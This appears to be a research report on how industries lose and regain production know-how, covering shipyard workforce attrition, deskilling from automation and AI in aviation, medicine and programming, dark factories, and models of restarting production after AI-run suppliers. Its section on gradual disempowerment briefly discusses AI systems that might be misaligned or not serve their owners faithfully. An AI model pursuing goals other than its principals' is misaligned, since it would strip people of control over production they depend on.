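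Suppliers limit how fast the yards can respond. About 27,000 of them serve the submarine programmes, but roughly 70 per cent of those making critical components have no competitor, so trouble at one firm can hold up a whole submarine. Some suppliers are keeping pace. BAE Systems is making two sets of Virginia propulsors a year, the rate the Navy wants, according to *BAE Systems nets $138M deal for Virginia-class submarine propulsors* (Bahtic, 2026). But a yard cannot use the second set until everything else for the second submarine is ready.

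### Recruits who leave

Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest cause of the recent delays. A generation of experienced shipyard workers has retired or soon will, and nearly all the major yards struggle to hire and keep replacements. Although these yards never closed, they are losing experienced workers in a slower version of the dispersal Birkler warned about.

Seidle, a Navy official, acknowledged in March 2025 that more than half of new shipyard recruits left within their first year (Breaking Defense, 2025). Attrition across the whole workforce is lower. The Navy estimates that major yards lose 10 to 20 per cent of their workers a year, and 30 per cent or more in some critical trades, according to Business Insider's *Young Submarine Workers Are Leaving for Less Demanding Jobs* (2026).

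Suppose half of 100 recruits leave in their first year and the rest then leave at 10 to 20 per cent a year. After five years, between 20 and 33 remain:

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.8^4 \approx 20, \qquad 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 33$$

The true number who stay may be higher, since workers who stay past the first year probably leave less often than average. Still, a yard that needs one more welder with five years' experience may have to hire three to five beginners now. Experienced workers must also spend time training beginners who later leave.

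In January 2026 NTSA, a trade association for training and simulation, described a report which found that training courses in the skilled trades produced too few workers and that many graduates needed retraining. Some had learned on old vessels without the equipment that modern yards use.

The Navy estimates that the shipbuilding industry must hire 250,000 skilled workers over a decade, but it matters more how many of them stay long enough to teach others.

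### Pay, designs and orders

Low pay explains much of the turnover. Navy officials told GAO that new workers leave for jobs that pay about the same and are less physically demanding. Shipyards in San Diego and the Northeast also have to recruit in expensive areas. In April 2025 the Navy added money for higher wages to a Virginia-class submarine contract, and one of the two submarine builders said recruiting and retention had already become easier.

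However, higher pay at one yard can hurt another. A shipbuilder working for the Coast Guard told GAO that it lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby yard where the Navy had helped pay for raises. Such moves give the submarine programme experienced workers but add nobody to the industry. For the industry's overall skill to grow, pay has to attract people from other industries and keep them.

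Some of the worst failures have come from starting construction before the design was finished. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before completing the basic design. More than three years after construction began, the functional design, which comes before the detailed drawings, was still only 87 per cent complete. In November 2025 the Navy cancelled four of the six. Commercial shipbuilders usually design and deliver a large, complex ship within about four years of the contract, which GAO attributes partly to finishing the design before they start building.

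This explanation fits the Virginias much less well. They are an established class that the yards once built far more quickly. The same is true of the Navy's destroyers, which are now 22 to 58 months late. The Navy has continued to change the Virginia's design, and some boats now carry an extra section for missiles, but these changes seem too small to explain an average delay of four years.

The Navy ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines a year for most of the decade, so unstable orders can't easily explain the recent slowdown. But the submarine tonnage under construction has grown by more than 70 per cent since 2014, partly because the yards now also build the much larger Columbia class. Counting only attack submarines therefore makes the yards look less productive than they are. CBO expects the tonnage to rise by another 70 per cent by 2031 under the Navy's 2025 plan, to almost three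 times the 2014 level.

The most convincing explanation is that the Navy increased its orders faster than the yards and suppliers could replace their retiring workers, and poor pay then prolonged the shortage. Electric Boat and Newport News still employ people who know how to build a nuclear submarine and can teach others, but they have too few of them. The United States has therefore mainly lost capacity, whereas Britain came closer to losing the knowledge of how to design submarines.

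### Borrowing skill from abroad

Britain's recovery depended on an ally that made a similar product, had recent experience and could spare a hundred people. Few navies could count on such an ally. Electric Boat is now behind on its own orders, and the United States has also agreed to sell Australia three to five attack submarines in the 2030s and 2040s, so the company's experts might be too busy to help another country in Britain's position.

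The Coast Guard is trying to buy foreign experience more directly. The United States built its last heavy icebreaker in the 1970s, and that ship entered service five years after its funding was approved. Its replacement will take at least ten years. The Coast Guard let the yard start building before the design was complete, so lack of practice is not the only reason for the delay. Partly because of these problems, it ordered the first two of its new medium icebreakers from a yard in Finland, whose companies design about 80 per cent of the world's icebreakers and build about 60 per cent.

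The Coast Guard expects the Finnish yard to deliver much sooner than an American one would, but construction had not begun as of April 2026. Even if the ships arrive on time, buying them from Finland will not by itself teach American workers how to build them.

Foreign ownership is another possible way to regain know-how, but a yard's workers do not automatically acquire the owner's experience. The Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri owns the Wisconsin yard that was building the Constellation frigates. Its experience was not enough to save a programme in which the Navy had ordered ships before finishing their design.

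South Korea has some of the world's largest and most productive shipyards, so it is an obvious source of help for the United States. The Korean group Hanwha bought a commercial shipyard in Philadelphia in December 2024. That yard is not among the eight that CBO lists as the main builders for the Navy and Coast Guard, so the purchase does not yet show whether Korean methods would speed up American warship construction. Skill in building tankers and container ships should help with steelwork, scheduling and the flow of parts, but less with reactors and submarine outfitting, for which the Barrow shipyard had to find people already building nuclear submarines.

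## Do people lose skills when machines do the work, and can AI help them relearn?

Shipyards lose skill when experienced people leave. Automation can also weaken the skills of people who stay, because a machine takes over the work that kept them in practice. Output continues, so managers may not notice the loss until the machine fails. Studies of pilots, doctors and programmers suggest that the risk is greatest for diagnosis and for skills people are still learning. AI can teach too, but it works best when learners still have to do the difficult part themselves.

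### Taking over from the machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. Their designers tend to see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator has to do the tasks the designers could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it goes wrong.

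Taking over from an automated system is difficult because control skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may be a novice again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual skill to control. A strange reading could then come from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

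Automation also makes operators worse at diagnosing faults. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator facing a sudden failure does not have that time. Watching a display does not make up for lost practice, since even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it.

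The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, which would maintain their skills as a warm line maintains a factory's. Where that is impractical, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately, and no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

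Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and examples from industry. She did not measure how quickly operators lose their skills, or which skills they lose first.

### What airline pilots forgot

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew some stretches with the automation on and others with parts of it off.

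The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells pilots how to move the controls, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew that way during the arrival phase, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed a few more assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the differences could have been due to chance.

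Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently, and only one avoided significant errors. Almost all could still tune the equipment, but the serious mistakes came from losing track of the aircraft's position and of what to do next. Seven pilots, for example, misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing.

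The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter failed, five pilots did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it away from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling readings in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

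A 1971 experiment found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying altogether. After four months they kept most of their hand-eye skill but were much worse at recalling procedures and doing mental calculations. In the 2014 study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing rather than just letting it run.

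The study has no record of how the pilots performed before they used automation, so some of the tasks may always have been hard for them. All 16 had learned to fly by hand thoroughly at the start of their careers, and skills that people never learned well might fade faster. If factory work is similar, a retired foundry worker might keep the feel for straightening a casting longer than the ability to work out why a batch has gone wrong.

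### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known study of AI and lost skill is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres.

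In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined with the software off. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused without it.

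Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the extra workload might explain the result. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing.

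*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but the average number of all adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm that drop.

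With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided before it was introduced. If AI helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the software after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials had already lost some skill.

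This observational study cannot settle the matter. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, which allows a fair comparison of assisted and unassisted procedures in the same months. But all 19 doctors were using it, so nobody knows how similar doctors without AI would have done over that winter. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it "hypothesis-generating".

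A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
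|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Their polyp detection rate afterwards looks higher than before, but the three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase, and the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, though a smaller one is possible.

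The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive and could have recovered soon after giving it up. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI and may have paid it little attention, so they would have had less opportunity to become dependent on it. The two studies also used different software and counted different growths.

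*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found no decline in unassisted detection. However, doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

Some loss may be acceptable if the machine is reliable. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to AI can give more attention to other parts. They want hospitals to measure performance both with and without AI, and to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators.

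### Skills that people never acquire

The pilots and the Polish doctors had mastered their work before machines took over part of it, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never master it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the decay of a skill someone once had. Such a loss is fairly easy to detect because earlier assessments show what the person could do. The remedy, in principle, is to resume practice. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison and needs full training.

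Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

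The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that the programmers who had used AI scored about 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

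Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

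Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Experience in a field may therefore not protect people when they learn a new tool in it. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study cannot show whether the gap would have lasted. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those now available. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work unprompted to reduce learning further.

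### AI as a tutor

Other trials have found both harm and benefit. The table gives results from five sets of experiments, which Fan (2026) collected in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Some results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Participants | What the AI did | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school mathematics students | Acted as an ordinary chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower than without AI |
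| The same trial, a separate group | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference from students without AI |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Helped on request | Worse by about 0.42 SD, mainly among those who asked for solutions |
| 120 people studying a subject | Acted as an unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
| 211 people taking a supervised test | Helped on request | Better by 0.27 SD, with most of the gain lasting a week |
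| 968 people practising empathic conversation | Assessed and guided their attempts | Better by 0.98 SD |

The mathematics trial shows that practice scores alone can mislead a manager about whether a training tool works. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but then did worse in the exam.

The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people learn more when they do the thinking and AI responds to their attempts than when AI supplies the answer. Fan considers this likely but unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned the kind of AI help people receive, but not how much of the thinking they do themselves. Too little help can also be a problem. In another trial Fan describes, students given only prompts to reflect revised their work less often than students given specific directions.

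People can also learn from AI in ordinary work. The review of AI and skills cites a study in which customer-support staff kept part of their productivity gains when the AI system was down. The staff still dealt with customers themselves, so they may have learned good answers by giving them.

### Guiding people's hands

Mathematics and programming can be learned at a desk, but restarting a factory also requires manual skill. Some of the closest tests of how AI affects manual skill come from medicine, because many procedures require people to keep their hands steady, handle unfamiliar equipment and correct mistakes quickly.

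In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had their hearts scanned with ultrasound by both a novice and an expert. Software guided the novices as they moved the probe and recorded automatically when it detected a good view. Five cardiologists assessed the recordings without knowing who had made them. They found no significant difference between the novices' and experts' recordings on the main questions, such as the size and function of the left side of the heart.

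The novices depended heavily on the software. Almost all the clips the software recorded automatically were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5 per cent of those the novices recorded manually. Part of that gap may be because novices recorded manually when a patient was hard to scan. The trial shows that AI can let a beginner do useful work immediately, which is different from teaching the beginner to do it alone.

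A smaller study, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, found the opposite. AI guidance improved the heart images of experienced users but not those of novices. The researchers suspect the novices could not yet handle the probe well enough to follow the advice. The novices had shorter training than those in earlier studies, and the sample was so small that the study could have missed a real benefit.

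AI-guided injections also depend on the operator's skill. *AI-navigated shoulder injection*, a review, describes a study of 20 novices and 20 experienced operators who all used AI navigation. The novices' first-attempt success rate was 22 per cent lower, and they made more mistakes with the AI system, such as holding the probe at the wrong angle. The review recommends one to two months of training, including hands-on practice.

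AI has done better as a coach in simulators. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Bronchoscopy is Superior to Human Expert Instruction* reports a London trial that randomly assigned critical-care doctors to learn to guide a camera through the airways with either an AI system or an expert tutor. All had done it at least once. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Bronchoscopy and Endobronchial Ultrasound*, the AI-trained group performed the simulated procedure faster and more efficiently. The same review describes a trial with 24 novices in which those trained with AI also finished their final assessment faster. Neither result shows how well the doctors would later treat patients.

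*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. Some of the tasks required dexterity and special equipment. One group could consult leading AI models, while the other had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks. Today's models may give better advice, but unless a chatbot can observe the work, it still has to rely on a beginner's account of what went wrong.

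### When advice on a screen is enough

On-screen advice seems to work best when the software can check the result and correct the learner immediately. Heart scanning suits it because the image is the product, and the software receives the same image that the person holding the probe sees. Factory work such as inspecting parts, aligning them under a camera or following a fixed assembly sequence is similar. In those jobs, AI might let newcomers produce acceptable work after little practice, as long as the system keeps running.

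Advice helps less when the worker has to judge force, heat or resistance by feel. A camera could show a foundry worker how far a casting is bent and in which direction, but not how hard to push to straighten it. Good feedback might help a learner spoil fewer castings, but the medical trials give no reason to expect it to replace practice altogether.

AI can help with diagnosis by suggesting causes and checks that a newcomer would not think of, which could be valuable when no experienced colleague is left. However, Bainbridge warned that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and get no practice at thinking for themselves. A plant that wants its workers to manage without AI could ask them to diagnose the problem themselves before the system shows its answer, and test them regularly with the AI switched off.

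An AI coach also needs a standard for good work. Cardiologists can agree on what counts as a usable heart image, but the FOGBANK team had to find out why its material was failing before a person or an AI could have taught a newcomer to make it properly.

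## Could people resume production after AI-run suppliers had displaced them?

An AI-run supplier is a producer where AI systems handle design, operation and management, and few or no people can do that work. As of December 2026, neither companies nor journalists had described a factory that went that far, so most of the answer has to be inferred from past restarts, which cannot settle the question. Those restarts suggest that people could probably take back production of one product, and with more difficulty one industry, if the AI systems kept producing and helped to teach them. Taking back many industries at once without that help would be much harder, and there is no close historical parallel.

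### What people still do in automated factories

Manufacturers have run some factories with nobody on the floor for more than 20 years. Engineers call them "dark" or "lights-out" factories because robots can work without lighting. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that the Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened its first fully automated line in 2001. By 2003, its Mount Fuji plant could run unsupervised for up to a month, and its robots built about 50 other robots a day.

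Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing makes about 10 million phones a year, and the company says the line is 81 per cent automated, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. People still supervise and maintain the machines. IMPO's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'* reports that Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robot technicians in 2024.

According to the consultancy Roland Berger, a process at the manufacturer MTU can make airfoils unattended for up to 66 hours, but the lights-out factory is still an aspiration for most of industry. Factories that make electronics, car bodies and batteries often limit unattended work to particular lines or night shifts, according to EY's *why autonomous manufacturing matters*. People supervise from control rooms, maintain the equipment, engineer the process and handle exceptions.

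*探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting the dark factories"), a report by Wu and Hong (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a machine-tool maker in Shenyang with three dark workshops. A worker there used to mind one or two machines and load them by hand. At an ore-processing plant, staff control the whole process from a room two kilometres away. More than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI, but that figure is a poor guide to who understands the process, since AI may be used for tasks such as detecting open flames and smoking, as in the Shenyang workshop.

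Evidence on AI in process design and purchasing is thinner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of suppliers among the decisions that firms may increasingly give to AI, but offers no figures on how many do so. General Dynamics is bringing in AI to coordinate its ammunition factories, a smaller role than designing a process that its engineers cannot follow.

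Even so, Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, plans to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automates, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Its supply chief said that success "heavily depends on a workforce with the skills" to expand and improve the technology. For now, know-how is moving from machine operators to technicians and engineers, and a supplier would become AI-run only when it no longer needed them either.

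### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. They think economies have served human needs fairly well partly because production needs human workers, who then spend their wages. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms to use it, and workers will lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. Governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes may also give them less attention.

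Two steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument concern know-how directly. In the first, "anticipatory disinvestment", people and firms stop investing in a skill before AI can do the job, because they expect AI to replace it. In the second, an economy directed mostly at AI activities might stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive, because people could no longer outbid other users for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another in a "production web" and have no commercial reason to protect people. They warn that humanity might be unable to recover from such a position.

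Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, is less pessimistic. People who own capital would still receive income from it when wages disappeared, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Davidson expects a few people to hold most of the power, but doubts that everyone would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people wanted. He asks for concrete cases in which people would have strong incentives to do something as harmful as giving up food production. He also argues that if the problem is gradual, people will have time to respond as it emerges, and AI can help them.

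Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out conflict and organised resistance, which could redirect or reverse the trend. Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that critics tend to rely on the state to correct the economy, or on culture to correct the state, even though all three would depend less on people for the same reason.

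The industrial evidence shows that people can earn income from production without knowing how to do it. A shareholder, for example, can own a foundry without being able to pour a casting. The capital income Davidson describes would let people buy goods from AI-run suppliers, but it would be of little use if those suppliers stopped and nobody else could make the goods. The evidence cannot show whether AI systems would serve their owners faithfully, which is also in dispute.

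Jedlička's point about responding in time also depends on how fast people can respond. Shipyards that never closed have struggled for years to replace retiring workers, even with more than $10 billion in aid for the submarine industry. If AI-run plants kept delivering, buyers would see no shortages and might not notice that know-how was disappearing. The organised resistance Jedlička describes might persuade a government to reverse course, but people would still have to learn the work.

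### Models of a way back

Even people who could relearn the work might have no commercial reason to do so. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this from a model of a cost-minimising firm. Once AI is cheaper than a worker, after allowing for risk, the firm does not go back to using human labour unless something else changes, such as the worker's skill, the risks of AI or the rules.

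*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests that firms may reduce their human share gradually, or that a whole industry may switch as soon as AI production becomes cheaper. A sudden switch would do more immediate harm to workers, but it might be easier to reverse in the first few years, while most experienced people were still of working age.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) includes the loss of skill in its model. Each person works either alone, earning an amount equal to their skill (from 0 to 1), or with AI, earning a benefit b. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy others who earn more. A population of experts adopts AI only if b is greater than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, anyone who tries working alone starts with almost no skill and must relearn enough for others to copy them before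 they give up. With the model's default settings, people return to working alone only if b falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population can stay with either way of working, depending on its history.

In Lambiotte's model, doubling the speed at which people relearn raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, but the speed at which they forget does not affect it. Faster forgetting instead shortens the time a temporary advantage of AI, such as low prices, must last to make people dependent. Helping people relearn may therefore do more to make a return possible than slowing their loss of skill. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and its workers need no machines or suppliers, so it probably understates how hard a return would be for a factory.

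Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, conclude that full dependence on AI would be almost irreversible. Their equation is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

where H is human capability, D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. Learning is slow when H is near zero, because people are assumed to need existing skill in order to learn more. Park and colleagues put the time for recovery at about 100/α.

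Their equation gives a less pessimistic result. If people take back all the work (D = 0), they reach half of full capability in about 4.6/α and 90 per cent in about 6.7/α. A population that starts with half its capability reaches 90 per cent in 2.2/α, so starting from nothing takes about three times as long. That is a serious delay, but the loss is far from irreversible. The harder problem in this model is persuading people to take back the work while AI does it better.

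No historical case tests the lowest part of the curve. Even the FOGBANK team worked in a functioning weapons industry and had plenty of related skill. Consistent with both this case and the models, *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) concludes that removing AI does not by itself restore a lost ability, but that apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining can.

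### What would make a restart harder

In most past restarts, people had once run the process. An AI system might design a process that no person had ever operated. The nearest precedent is the shell plant at Mesquite, whose engineers had no earlier run of good shells to learn from. People taking over an AI-run plant would have one advantage over those engineers, because the process would have worked before. But an AI operator could overlook something like the FOGBANK impurity as easily as the staff at Y-12 did.

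The Stinger line had retirees to call back as teachers, but a plant that people had never run would have none. If AI had also displaced workers in related trades, the plant could not recruit teachers from those trades, as Birkler's aircraft makers could.

A plant built for robots may have no room for people to work, and its products may have joints that no hand can reach. Switching to hand assembly could require a new design and new qualification tests, as automating the Stinger's seeker would have required. People could instead keep the robots and learn to run them, but then they would depend on whoever made and repaired the robots.

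Losing suppliers, machine tools and repair firms together would probably do the most damage. The aircraft makers Birkler studied could still rely on many of their old suppliers, but the Impossible Project had to develop a new film because a few ingredients were missing. Machine tools and robots matter especially because so many other factories need them. Dark factories already make them too, as Fanuc and the Shenyang workshops show.

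### What would make it easier

An AI-run plant could keep much better records than Y-12 did. Its control software could log the settings and test results for every unit, along with every change of supplier. These records would contain most of what the manufacturers in Birkler's study wanted for a restart, except the tools and anything the sensors had not measured.

People would also need the right to use the records and the ability to open and understand them. The Impossible Project had no right to use Polaroid's formulas, and former workers at Mesquite said the Turkish supplier withheld passwords for important machines. To keep the option of a restart, a buyer would therefore need to obtain a legal right to the records, and a test copy in a form people could use, while the supplier was still cooperating.

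AI could help teach newcomers, as long as they did the difficult part themselves. However, nobody has published a trial of AI teaching people to restart a factory.

The greatest advantage would be that output could continue while people trained. In the troubled restarts, production had already stopped or fallen short when the relearning began, and each spoiled batch lengthened the delay. If an AI-run foundry kept delivering, newcomers could spoil castings for years without causing a shortage, and could compare each attempt with a good casting made the same day. The closest precedent is Electric Boat's help to Barrow, which it gave while still building submarines itself.

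People could also restart a supply chain faster if the AI-run plants kept producing. Suppose a product has three tiers of suppliers, and each tier needs two years to train its people and qualify its process. If the AI-run plants provide good materials in the meantime, all three tiers can prepare in parallel and be ready after two years. If each tier has to wait for deliveries from the one below, the restart takes six years. Real supply chains would fall in between, since people can do some training without the right materials.

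### How long experienced people would last

Suppose that the ages of an industry's workers are spread evenly over a 40-year career and that the industry stops hiring. After t years, the share still of working age is

$$1-\frac{t}{40}$$

If careers run from 25 to 65 and hiring stops, half of the original workforce remains after 20 years and none after 40. If AI took over the work when hiring stopped, those left after 20 years would average only ten years' experience, because the most experienced people retire first. If retirees could return to teach until they are 75, a quarter of the original workforce would still be available after 40 years, ignoring death, illness and the fading of skill without practice.

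A trade would start to decline before AI took it over, because people would invest less in it once they expected the takeover. If young people avoided the trade for the ten years before AI could do the work, a quarter of its workforce would already have retired by the takeover. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that replacing beginners with AI saves money immediately but removes the route by which people become experts.

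Employers have little reason to prevent this loss of know-how. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) draws on the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms do not pay for general training, because workers can take the skill to another employer. A firm would find it even harder to justify training workers in a skill that is useful only if AI fails. Its customers and the country would get most of the benefit, so they would probably have to pay for the training.

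Laws on human oversight may not give people the skills to resume production. The European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but a person can learn to notice a fault and stop a machine without learning to make its product.

### Three cases compared with stocks

A slow restart does little harm if people have enough of the product to manage in the meantime. Let S be the stock, d the amount people use each year and q the amount that AI-run plants continue to make each year. If q is less than d, the stock lasts for

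$$C=\frac{S}{d-q}$$

years. A stock equal to one year's use lasts one year if production stops, but five years if production continues at 80 per cent of use. A shortage follows if the restart takes longer than C. The times in the table rest on assumptions set out below it, and real cases could differ greatly.

| Case | Restart time | Stock lasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, AI helping | 3 years | 5 years | No shortage |
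| One industry, AI helping | 6 years | 5 years | A possible shortage in the sixth year |
| Many industries, AI withdrawn | At least 6 years | 6 months | A shortage of at least 5½ years |

#### One product, with AI helping

Suppose a navy wants people to make a valve that now comes from an AI-run foundry. The three-year figure in the table is the average for major aircraft restarts in Birkler's study. A valve is much simpler than an aircraft, but the people making it would have to learn a process that perhaps no person had ever run.

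The foundry gives up a fifth of its output so that trainees can use its furnaces, and the navy holds one year's stock, which covers the shortfall for five years. If the restart took six years, the navy could protect its supply by giving the trainees less furnace time. If training used only a tenth of the foundry's output, the same stock would last ten years. The navy could also stop the restart and keep buying from the foundry. NNSA could not have done this with FOGBANK, because nobody else was making it.

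Past restarts are similar enough to this case to be useful evidence. Restarting production seems likely to succeed as long as the rest of the industry still employs people.

#### One industry, with AI helping

Suppose people want to take back a whole castings industry that needs 10,000 skilled workers. It stopped hiring 20 years ago, so about 5,000 of its former workers are still of working age, and one in ten agrees to return. If each of these 500 people trains four newcomers over two years, the skilled workforce grows to 2,500. If all 2,500 then do the same, it reaches 12,500 after four years.

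If half the newcomers leave, as more than half of new American shipyard recruits did within a year, the workforce only triples every two years:

$$500 \rightarrow 1{,}500 \rightarrow 4{,}500 \rightarrow 13{,}500$$

The industry then needs six years to pass 10,000 trained people. A year's stock would last five years if AI-run foundries worked at 80 per cent. But 4,500 people would be trained by the fourth year, and their castings would probably make up the missing 20 per cent. The estimate is also generous, because few foundry workers would be ready to teach after two years.

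A restart 40 years after hiring stopped would depend much more on AI teachers. If only 20 people could learn the trade at first, and the workforce again tripled every two years, it would take 12 years to reach 10,000 workers. A good AI teacher could be copied to train thousands of people at once, but no trial has yet tested whether AI can teach factory skills to people who have no experienced colleagues.

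#### Many industries, without AI's help

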